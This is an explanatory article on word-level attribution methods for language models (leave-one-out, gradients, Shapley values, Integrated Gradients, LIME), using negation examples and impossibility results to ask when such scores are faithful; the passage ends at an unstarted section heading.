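# Are word-level explanations of language models justified when negation, context and word interactions matter?

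## How words are scored, and what faithful and plausible mean

A word-level explanation of a language model gives each input word a number that is meant to indicate how much the word contributed to one output. These word scores are also called attributions. Most models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the scores apply to tokens. Software usually highlights words that raised the output in one colour and words that lowered it in another, with deeper shades for larger scores. People use the highlights to decide whether to rely on an output, or to find out what caused a bad one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main families of methods, including masking words, taking gradients, fitting a simple local model and averaging over groups of words. All of these date from 2017 or earlier, and researchers have since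 adapted them to models that generate text.

Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels the film review "The film was not good" as negative. Several popular scoring methods would colour "not" red and leave "good" uncoloured. A reader could infer that "good" made no difference, so the verdict would survive its deletion. A reader could also infer that "not" is a negative word for this model and will push other reviews towards a negative verdict too, or only that the two scores add up to the model's output. These are separate claims about the model, and for the classifier worked through below, only the third is true.

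### Masking and the value function

Checking any of these claims means running the model again on altered text. The usual method is masking, in which the experimenter removes a word or replaces it with a neutral placeholder and measures how the output changes. The value function f(S) is the model's output score when only the words in the set S are visible. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where f(S) is what a group of players S can earn without the others. For a sentiment classifier, a convenient output score is the log odds of "positive", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative". Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2 means a probability of about 88 per cent that the label is "positive", and −2 means about 12 per cent.

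Suppose "The film was" has no influence on this classifier, so that only two words matter, and masking yields four values:

- f(nothing) = 0
- f(good) = +2
- f(not) = 0
- f(not good) = −2

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. "Good" is positive on its own, "not" has no particular sentiment on its own, and "not good" is negative.

A model is additive if its output is a constant plus one fixed number for each visible word. An additive classifier with the first three values would have to give "not good" a score of +2, and this one gives −2. The gap is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

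f(not good) − f(not) − f(good) + f(nothing) = −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4

Because the interaction is large enough to change the sign, the phrase is also a case of polarity reversal.

Some text classifiers are additive, and for them one number per word is a complete account. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME, one of the most popular scoring methods, gives the desired scores for a linear classifier. Up to a constant and small errors, each word's score is its coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF value (a standard measure of how often the word occurs in the document, discounted for words that are common across documents).

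Computing f(S) requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, distinguish three common choices. The first replaces the absent word with a fixed reference, such as a blank. The second draws replacements from a background collection, regardless of the remaining words, and averages the results. The third averages only over replacements that are likely given the remaining words. The second and third agree only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence rarely are. For the word before "good", the second might draw "table", while the third might draw "very", "so", or "not" itself. The value of f(good) can therefore depend on this choice, whichever scoring method is used.

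Masked text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the output then reflects extrapolation and is poor evidence about the word. Their remedy is to train the model on masked text from the start, so that masked inputs resemble its training data.

### Six scores for "not good"

The simplest way to score a word is to give the model that word alone and compute f(word) − f(nothing). "Not" gets 0 and "good" gets +2. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, show the problem with a line from a negative film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" matters a great deal to that verdict, but only through the words it applies to. By itself it is neither positive nor negative, so this method should score it at about zero.

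Leave-one-out starts from the other end, with the full text, and masks one word:

score of a word = f(all words) − f(all words except this one)

The score for "not" is f(not good) − f(good) = −2 − 2 = −4, and the score for "good" is f(not good) − f(not) = −2 − 0 = −2. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, were early to apply this idea to neural text classifiers. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased a word, and averaged it over all test sentences containing that word.

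*AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, uses the same arithmetic in practice. A word's score is the probability of the predicted class with the word present minus the probability without it, and a large positive score means the word supports the prediction. The sign of a score depends on which output it refers to. For "not good", the predicted class is "negative", so "not" scores +0.76 and "good" scores +0.38, although both scores were below zero in log odds of "positive".

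A model that writes text has no class to predict, but its response has a probability. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) compare the response's probability given the full prompt with its probability when a single token is left unspecified. The token's score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. To calculate the second, they average over every token that could fill that position, rather than deleting the token, and weight each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt according to the model's own probabilities. A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with some other token in that position.

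A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. Words can't be changed slightly, but a neural network turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, whose values can change by any amount. To imitate this in the example, let n and g stand for "not" and "good", each running from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible), and interpolate between the four values with the function f = 2g − 4ng. The slope with respect to n is −4g, and the slope with respect to g is 2 − 4n. At the full text, n = g = 1, so the gradients are −4 and −2, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

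They agree because this function is linear in each word separately. Real networks are not linear in this way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with a single input whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Where the output is flat, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1. Madsen and colleagues make the general objection that a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while people usually care about the effect of removing the word.

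The Shapley value lets the words appear one at a time and credits each with the change in f at the moment it appears. If "not" comes first, it contributes 0 and "good" then contributes −2. If "good" comes first, it contributes +2 and "not" then contributes −4. Averaging over the two orders gives −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". For a text of d words the formula is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

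where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the software family SHAP, gave the main argument for it. They considered all explanations of additive form and proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions at once. The scores must sum to the model's output (counting the baseline as a constant). A word that was never in the text must get zero. And if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall.

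Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs the plateau problem by collecting gradients along the way from a neutral input x′ to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example both words fade in together, so n = g = α. The slope for "not" is −4α, which averages to −2 as α goes from 0 to 1; the slope for "good" is 2 − 4α, which averages to 0. The scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is −2 here. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, so comparing the scores' total with −2 is a practical check on the approximation. With 20 steps the published recipe gives −2.1 and −0.1, which add up to −2.2, so one would take more steps. For text, the paper recommends an all-zero embedding as the neutral input, though it acknowledges that this corresponds to no valid text.

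Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value here because the function has a simple shape, and the two can easily differ for other functions. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the entire path. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective, which seems fair.

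LIME, finally, fits a surrogate, a simple function that stands in for the model around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mask random selections of words, record the model's output for each masked text z, and look for the linear function h that minimises

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − h(z) )²

The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficients of h are the word scores, and a cap on their number keeps the display short. If all four versions of "not good" get the same weight, the best fit is h = 1 − 2n + 0g, which gives "not" a score of −2 and "good" a score of 0, as with the Shapley value. But the fit is poor, since it misses each of the four outputs by 1 and accounts for only half of their variance.

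The scores also depend on the weights. Weights in the ratio 9:3:3:1, from the full text down to the empty one, give scores of −3 and −1. The more the weighting favours nearly complete texts, the closer the scores come to those from leave-one-out. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values for any model.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the model and showing users that estimate. Their opening illustration is a patient record that a model classifies as flu, with "no fatigue" as a single item of evidence against the diagnosis. Someone had already joined the negation to its word, and the record would raise the same problem as "not good" if "no" and "fatigue" were separate items.

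### Different questions, different numbers

| Score | What it measures | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | Effect with everything else masked | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Leave-one-out; gradient | Effect of removal from the full text | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Shapley value; Integrated Gradients | Average effect while the text builds up | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Evenly weighted linear fit | Average effect over all four maskings | −2 | 0 | −2 |

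All of these rows are correct. They differ because a word's effect alone, the effect of removing it here, and its average effect are different quantities whenever words interact. In this example, each score is the word's isolated effect plus some share of the interaction of −4. The isolated score includes none of the interaction. Leave-one-out adds all of it to both "not" and "good", counting it twice, so its total overshoots. The averaging methods add half to each word.

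So the 0 for "good" comes from +2 and −2 cancelling out. Removing "good" here moves the output by two units, from clearly negative to an even chance, yet the evenly weighted fit gives the word no weight. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) gives a common description of LIME, that the words whose removal moves the prediction most receive the largest weight, which is right for an additive model but not in this case.

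Most scoring methods do take context into account, although people sometimes blame this problem on methods that ignore it. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "not" with "good" present, and the Shapley value measures it both with and without "good". The context is lost at the last step, when several different effects are reduced to one number. Suppose a second classifier is purely additive, so that "not" lowers the log odds by 2 wherever it appears and "good" has no effect. Its Shapley values are also −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". The highlighted sentence would therefore look the same for both classifiers, even though the first reverses the meaning of "good" and the second gives it no weight.

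Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes the two models. The first classifier would get scores of 0 for "not", +2 for "good" and −4 for the pair, which reproduce all four outputs. The second would get −2, 0 and 0. Sun describes explanations of this kind, which score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer phrases. The motivating example is a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both, which can't be seen from either occurrence alone.

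Methods disagree considerably on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since each rests on its own assumptions. That is true when the purpose of the scores is unspecified. But if the scores are meant to show what would happen if "good" were removed, there is a right answer, and a score of 0 is wrong.

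### Keeping to the neighbourhood

Averaging over contexts takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used film reviews that average about 326 words, and an exact Shapley value for a text of that length would require the model's output on 2³²⁶ subsets of words, a number with 99 digits. Most software therefore estimates the value from a sample of subsets. Chen and colleagues proposed two shortcuts that assume that words far apart in a text interact weakly.

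L-Shapley (L for local) computes the ordinary Shapley value of a word within a window of k words on either side and ignores the words outside it. C-Shapley (C for connected) further restricts the calculation to unbroken runs of words that contain the target, because a subset such as "It not heartwarming" hardly ever occurs in real text, while "not heartwarming" does, and the contribution of "not" should be about the same in both. A run of u words has weight 2 / ((u + 2)(u + 1)u), which is 1/3 for a single word, 1/12 for a run of two and 1/30 for a run of three. The weights are different for runs that touch the start or end of the text. On a two-word text such as "not good", both methods reduce to the Shapley value.

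The paper compares the methods on 1,000 test texts from each of three collections, masking the top-scored words and measuring how far the log odds of the predicted class fell. Every method could query the model four times per word of text. L-Shapley did best for a convolutional network on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat the other methods on news articles. On questions and answers from Yahoo, with a recurrent network, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did badly. The paper suggests that this is probably because the recurrent network picks up on rather long phrases.

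The paper's example sentence shows how that could happen. The query budget limited L-Shapley to one neighbour on each side of a word. For "not", that includes "heartwarming" but misses "entertaining", three words away, although the paper names both as the words that matter most. C-Shapley could use runs of up to four words, enough to cover "not heartwarming or entertaining".

### Faithful, plausible, justified

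In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

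The worst combination is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against using people's performance as a test of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to anything the model computed. Sun accordingly treats utility, or usefulness to a person with a task, as a third property alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

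Plausibility can also mislead in the "not good" example. Some readers will find it natural for "good" to be green because it is a word of praise, while others will want both words to be red because the phrase is a complaint. Each group can find a row in the table that matches its expectations, but that match doesn't show what the classifier does.

Faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody can look up a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Highlights rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and "not good" violates it because "not" changes what "good" contributes. They also consider strict faithfulness unattainable, since any explanation simplifies and somebody will always find a counter-example. They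 call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. This approach seems right for word scores, since a method could do well on most of the sentences a classifier is given and badly on the negated ones.

The most common tests of faithfulness delete the top-scored words or keep only those. Madsen and colleagues give a definition that covers these tests and others. An attribution is faithful with respect to a set of interventions if its scores predict the observed effects within some tolerance, and if the model was trained to handle interventions of that kind. When the intervention is masking, leave-one-out predicts the effect of removing either word alone exactly, but it predicts a rise of 6 for removing both, when the output rises by only 2. The Shapley value predicts the joint removal correctly and is off by 2 for each single removal. Whether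 either set of scores counts as faithful therefore depends on which removals are tested and how much error is tolerated.

We therefore call a word score justified for a particular conclusion if that conclusion holds for the model. The Shapley scores of −2 and 0 justify concluding that the two words together lowered the log odds by 2, but not that "good" could be removed without effect.

They also don't justify applying the −2 for "not" to the next review. If that review contains "not bad", "not" may well raise the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, objected to their own earlier method because a reader of a linear explanation cannot tell which other inputs it covers. Their alternative is the anchor, an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same whatever else changes. An anchor for the film review might be that if "not" and "good"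 both occur, the verdict is negative. Such a rule includes both words and makes clear when it applies. It may sometimes be wrong, as with "not only good but brilliant", but one can measure its error rate.

### Where context causes trouble

Negation is the most familiar difficulty, as in "not good", where one word changes the sign of the other. It is one kind of context-dependent impact, in which the same word has different effects in different sentences. This also happens without negation. Li and colleagues found many cases by looking for words whose erasure improved their classifier's prediction. One was "shame", in a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it", where the word describes the film's effect on people and does not criticise the film. Another was "bonehead", in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

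In these examples, the scores looked strange because the model had used the words' usual meanings without accounting for context, and erasing those words moved its prediction closer to the correct label. An odd highlight can therefore be a faithful explanation of a model that handles context badly.

Weighting is how much a word counts, as opposed to its direction. In "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", another sentence from the same list, "pleasing" is still praise but carries little weight against "routine". A single number per word has to combine direction and weight, so a small score may mean that the word is weak, or that it is strong but its context has discounted it.

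The remaining case is relations between words, where an effect belongs to a group of words rather than to any one of them. In "never fails to impress", the effect depends on three words together. Suppose "impress" alone scores +2, "fails to impress" and "never impress" score −2 each, the full phrase scores +2, and every combination without "impress" scores 0. Leave-one-out then gives "fails" a score of +4, as if the word itself were strongly positive. Adding pair scores does not solve the problem. "Fails" and "impress" have an interaction of −4, as do "never" and "impress", so single words and pairs together predict −6 for the phrase. The model's output is +2, and the missing +8 belongs to the three words jointly.

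## What calculation and proof show about one score per word

The evenly weighted linear fit accounted for half of the variance in the "not good" table, and no choice of scores fits the table better. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that when every masking counts equally, the additive function closest to a model in squared error gives each word its Banzhaf value, which is the change in output when the word is added, averaged over every subset of the other words. With two words, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same. R², the share of the variance that the best fit accounts for, therefore measures how close a model is to additive on a particular text. It is 1 for an additive model and 0.5 for "not good".

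### Reversal and strengthening

"Very", like "not", does little on its own and mainly changes the effect of the word after it. Suppose a classifier gives 0 when both words of "very good" are masked, +2 for "good" alone, 0 for "very" alone and +3 for "very good". The best additive fit is −0.25 + 0.5v + 2.5g, where v and g are 1 when the word is visible and 0 when it is masked. This misses each output by only 0.25, and R² is about 0.96. The scores are also a fair guide to deletion, unlike those for "not good". They predict that the output will fall by 0.5 without "very" and by 2.5 without "good", and the real falls are 1 and 3.

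If a and b are the Banzhaf values of two words and I is their interaction, then

R² = (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + I²/4)

This is 4 / (4 + 4) for "not good" and 6.5 / 6.75 for "very good". In the table, "good" alone is always +2 and the modifier alone is always 0, so only the output for the whole phrase varies.

| What the modifier does to "good" | Output for the phrase | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | +4 | 0.91 |
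| Raises it by half, as in "very good" | +3 | 0.96 |
| Halves it | +1 | 0.91 |
| Cancels it | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reverses it, as in "not good" | −2 | 0.50 |
| Reverses and doubles it | −4 | 0.53 |

Of all possible outputs for the phrase, an exact reversal gives the lowest R² here. Moderate strengthening and weakening are nearly additive, so one number per word describes them fairly well. These outputs are invented, so R² on real models has to be measured.

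One score per word can fit worse when three words interact than when two do. In the earlier example of "never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" each reverse "impress" and together restore it, all three Banzhaf values are zero. The best additive fit predicts 0 for every combination of words, so R² is 0. Adding scores for pairs of words raises R² only to 0.5. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) shows how to calculate R² in general for fits that include groups of up to k words.

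The Shapley values for the same phrase are +2/3 for each word. They differ from the Banzhaf values because they come from a differently weighted fit. For d words, of which s are visible, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight as

(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of d. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text, which amounts to requiring the fit to match those two outputs exactly. So the scores do add up to +2, and a highlighter would show three equally green words. Nobody could tell from this display that deleting "never" would turn the verdict from clearly positive to clearly negative.

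### One set of scores, many models

The classifier that reverses "good" and the additive one, in which "not" always lowers the output by 2, have the same Shapley values, −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". But deleting "not" moves the reversing classifier's output from −2 to +2, a confident positive prediction, while the additive classifier's output moves only to 0, an even chance of positive or negative.

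There are infinitely many other classifiers with these scores. Take any number t and suppose that

- f(nothing) = 0
- f(good) = t
- f(not) = t − 2
- f(not good) = −2

The Shapley value of "not" is half of (t − 2) plus half of (−2 − t), which is −2 for every t, and the value of "good" is always 0. Setting t = 2 gives the reversing classifier, and t = 0 gives the additive one. Since t is also the output after "not" is deleted, that output can be anything while the score of "not" stays at −2. If t = −5, deleting "not" makes the output more negative, even though the word has a negative score.

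A text of d words has 2^d maskings. Once the output for the empty text is known, the Shapley values fix only d further quantities. That leaves 2^d − d − 1 undetermined, a number that grows from 1 for two words to 1,013 for ten. Any summary leaves something out, so this is a serious objection only if the missing information is what the reader wanted to know.

### When scores do no better than guessing

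Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. Their theorem concerns scores for features, meaning any input variables, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. It applies to every scoring method with two properties:

- **Complete**: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole collection.
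- **Linear**: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

The theorem imagines a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a little from its present value, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the scores and may also toss a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's rule by its worst case. Its specificity is the lowest probability of the answer "falls" among all models where the output really does fall, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of the answer "rises" among all those where it rises. They prove that

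specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" at random 30 per cent of the time gets a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. So no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small interval the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions with any chosen shape inside the interval and straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can easily represent such functions.

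Under these assumptions, a single feature is enough for a counterexample. By completeness, the feature's score is the model's output at the present value minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the function outside the interval changes that average, so the score can take any value while the function inside the interval stays the same. Two models can therefore both give the feature a score of zero, even though one function rises inside the interval and the other falls.

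Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. A model computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies across people with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the score for x is +2. The curve peaks at x = 1, so any change in x lowers the output, yet the positive score might well lead that person to raise x further.

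It is less clear how much of this applies to words. The theorem assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either visible or masked has only two values, so there is no third value at which the function's slope could change. If a model uses each word separately, a complete and linear method gives each word a score exactly equal to the effect of deleting it. Under masking, the failure must therefore come from interactions between words, as in the family of classifiers with the free number t.

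The theorem applies more directly to Integrated Gradients, which works on embeddings, because embeddings are continuous. But the theorem concerns how the output responds to a change in one coordinate of an embedding, and few people who look at a highlighted review want to know that.

A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often the scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore analysed a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign (the opposite of the slope's) between a quarter and half of the time.

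They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starts. On 20 test examples, they used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked these predictions against what the networks did when the feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near guessing on images. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about language models.

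### Shapley values outside additive models

Kumar and colleagues ask what a Shapley value means when a model isn't additive. The meaning is simple for additive models such as a linear model with independent features, where a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

Their contrasting case is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero while any feature is missing, so the last feature added gets all the credit. Each feature is last equally often, so each gets 1/d of the output. With the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. But raising the smallest value by 1 would multiply the output by 11, while raising the largest by 1 would increase it by only a tenth.

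Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty partly to additivity, a condition in the classical definition of the Shapley value that requires the scores for the sum of two models to equal the sum of the two models' scores. Without this condition, another rule is possible, which gives an equal share to every feature that has any effect. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it ignores the sizes of the coefficients. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models if the reader wants to know which change would move the output most. This criticism is fair for a pure product but too strong in general, because the words in "very good" also interact, yet their scores are close to the effects of deleting each word.

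In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) combine the two cases in the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0, each gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. They propose grouping the features that interact and giving each group one score. Here, x₁ gets 1 and the pair x₂ and x₃ gets 2.

"Not good" would get a single score of −2, which correctly describes what the phrase contributed but doesn't show that one word reversed the other. The method could also produce very large groups, since it joins any features whose interaction exceeds a threshold. Most words in a language model probably interact at least slightly, and there is a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot represent additive models. With a low threshold, the whole text might become one group.

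Dividing the input more finely also changes the scores. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact duplicate of a feature can change the scores of all the features, even though the duplicate adds no information. They show this for a value function that averages over replacements that are likely given the visible features.

Splitting a word into tokens could produce the same effect. Suppose "not heartwarming" has the same four outputs as "not good", so that "not" scores −2 and "heartwarming" scores 0. Suppose also that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "heartwarming" into "heart" and "warming", and that either piece is enough to infer the other. "Not" then scores −2.67 and each piece scores +0.33. "Heartwarming" has gone from uncoloured to green, although the classifier treats the phrase as before.

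### Errors over every subset

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how large the error must be if one score per word cannot be exact. It studies self-attributing networks, which compute their output as a sum of scores for parts of the input. In the per-feature version, each part is a single feature. Insertion error compares the sum of the scores in a subset of features with the true output when only that subset is visible. Deletion error compares the same sum with the true change in output when the subset is removed. The total error adds up the absolute differences over all 2^d subsets of the d features.

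For deletion, the target function equals 1 if all d words are present and 0 otherwise. Removing one or more words lowers its value by 1, so the scores in every non-empty subset should add up to 1. This is already impossible with two words, because each would need a score of 1 and the pair would then total 2. For insertion, the target function is the sum of two products, one over the first two thirds of the words and one over the last two thirds.

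You and colleagues proved lower bounds on the total error for both deletion and insertion. They then computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to them, with exponents of 0.665 per feature for deletion and 0.198 for insertion. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 features, and conclude that per-feature networks fundamentally cannot model high-dimensional data.

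The totals look less dramatic beside the number of subsets, which doubles with every feature and so has an exponent of ln 2, about 0.693. Both fitted exponents are smaller, and the mean error per subset therefore falls as texts get longer. At 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets:

| Test | Fitted total error | Mean error per subset |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | about 200 | about 0.0002 |
| Deletion | about 185,000 | about 0.18 |

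But an explanation can have a small mean error and still be useless. The insertion error is tiny because both products are zero for nearly every subset, so a score of zero for every word is almost always right. Those scores would also give 0 for the full text, where the output is 2.

The deletion case can be solved exactly. The words are interchangeable, so they can all have the same score, and with 20 words a score of 0.1 minimises the total error. The minimum is C(20, 10) − 1 = 184,755, close to the fitted value. These scores correctly predict an effect of 1 for removing ten words, but they predict 0.1 for removing one word, when the true effect is also 1. This error hardly affects the mean because only 20 of the roughly one million subsets contain a single word, but most readers of a highlight have single-word deletions in mind. Scores of 1 would be correct for all single-word deletions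 but would predict an effect of 10 for removing ten words.

The theorem applies to networks built to produce their own scores, as does the conclusion about what such networks can model. An ordinary classifier loses no accuracy when a separate method scores its words, because the scores don't constrain what it computes. But the arithmetic assumes only that each word has one number and that someone adds these numbers to predict the effect of a subset, so LIME scores and Shapley values used this way have the same minimum error.

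Scoring groups of words removes the error. You and colleagues prove that if the target is a polynomial with m terms, at most m groups are enough to predict the effect of every insertion and deletion exactly. "Not good" needs two groups, "good" and the pair. "Never fails to impress" needs four: "impress", each of the two pairs that include it, and all three words together. Any function of which words are visible and which are masked is such a polynomial, so an exact explanation always exists. But for an input of d words, the polynomial may have up to 2^d − 1 terms besides the constant, so the explanation may be long. In practice, You and colleagues train their network to choose at most 20 groups per input.

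### Rankings across retrained models

A different impossibility result comes from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, who checked their proof by computer in the proof language Lean. It concerns rankings of features by overall importance, when some of the features are correlated, and three properties that one might want from such a ranking:

- **Faithful**: it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
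- **Stable**: it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete**: it ranks every pair, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when two features are so closely correlated that one training run produces a model that relies more on the first and another run produces a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If the ranking is also stable, the order is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and accepting ties.

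"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to the output. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of such methods.

The result has little bearing on "not good". It concerns importance over a whole dataset and across several models, whereas a highlighted review explains one output of one model. If a company uses a single fixed classifier, that explanation doesn't depend on whether another training run would have produced a different classifier. The cause also differs, because the ranking can be unstable even when the model is additive. For example, Caraker and colleagues cover the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the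 rest.

It would matter to someone who uses highlights to learn what sentiment classifiers in general pick up from reviews. If "waste" and "time" nearly always occur together in the training data, for instance, one classifier might rely mostly on "waste" in "waste of time" and a retrained one mostly on "time".

### Worst cases and trained models

Most of these theorems allow for any model in a large class, including many that nobody would train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm might make the scores more useful in practice than their theory guarantees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the models a user considers plausible and keep those that match the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows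 down how the remaining models could behave on other inputs.

By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size but informative about trees of small depth. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those with small slopes and curvature. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, but knowing something else about the model, such as a limit on its complexity, can make explanations informative.

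With two words, a word's effect in the full text is its Shapley value plus half the interaction, so a bound on the interaction also bounds how far the effect can be from the score. If an auditor could guarantee that the interaction lies between −1 and +1, a score of −2 for "not" would mean that its effect lies between −2.5 and −1.5. Without such a guarantee, the effect could be anything. In longer texts, a word's effect includes the whole of every interaction it takes part in, while its Shapley value includes only an equal share of each, so a guarantee would also have to cover interactions among larger groups of words.

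The reply that worst cases are rare is weaker for negation than for most other things. If "good" scores +2 and "not" scores 0, a classifier that correctly gives "not good" a negative score must have an interaction below −2. Any competent sentiment model has to behave this way, so the example doesn't depend on an artificial function. The score of a review without reversals may be close to additive, and the highlights may then be a good guide to what deleting words would do.

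Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then query the model directly. They prove that this works for detecting whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. With continuous features, it can take many evaluations. In their example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect a real dependence more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms.

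Deleting words takes much less computation. Running the classifier on "good" gives +2, which shows that "not good" would no longer be negative without "not". An exact Shapley calculation also needs that output, but averages it with the others. A 20-word sentence has 20 single-word deletions and 190 two-word deletions, which is manageable for most models. The earlier problems with masked text still apply.

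## Separating a word's direction from its weight

In the earlier example of "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", "routine" outweighs "pleasing" without reversing it. Suppose a classifier gives 0 for the empty text, +3 for "pleasing" alone, −1 for "routine" alone and −0.6 for the two together. An additive model would give +2 for the pair, which has the wrong sign. A weighted average with a tenth of the weight on "pleasing" and nine tenths on "routine" gives −0.6.

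In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that transformers behave more like the average than the sum. If so, the problem affects most scoring methods. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several others explain the output with an additive function and differ only in how they compute its coefficients.

### Why repeating a word changes nothing

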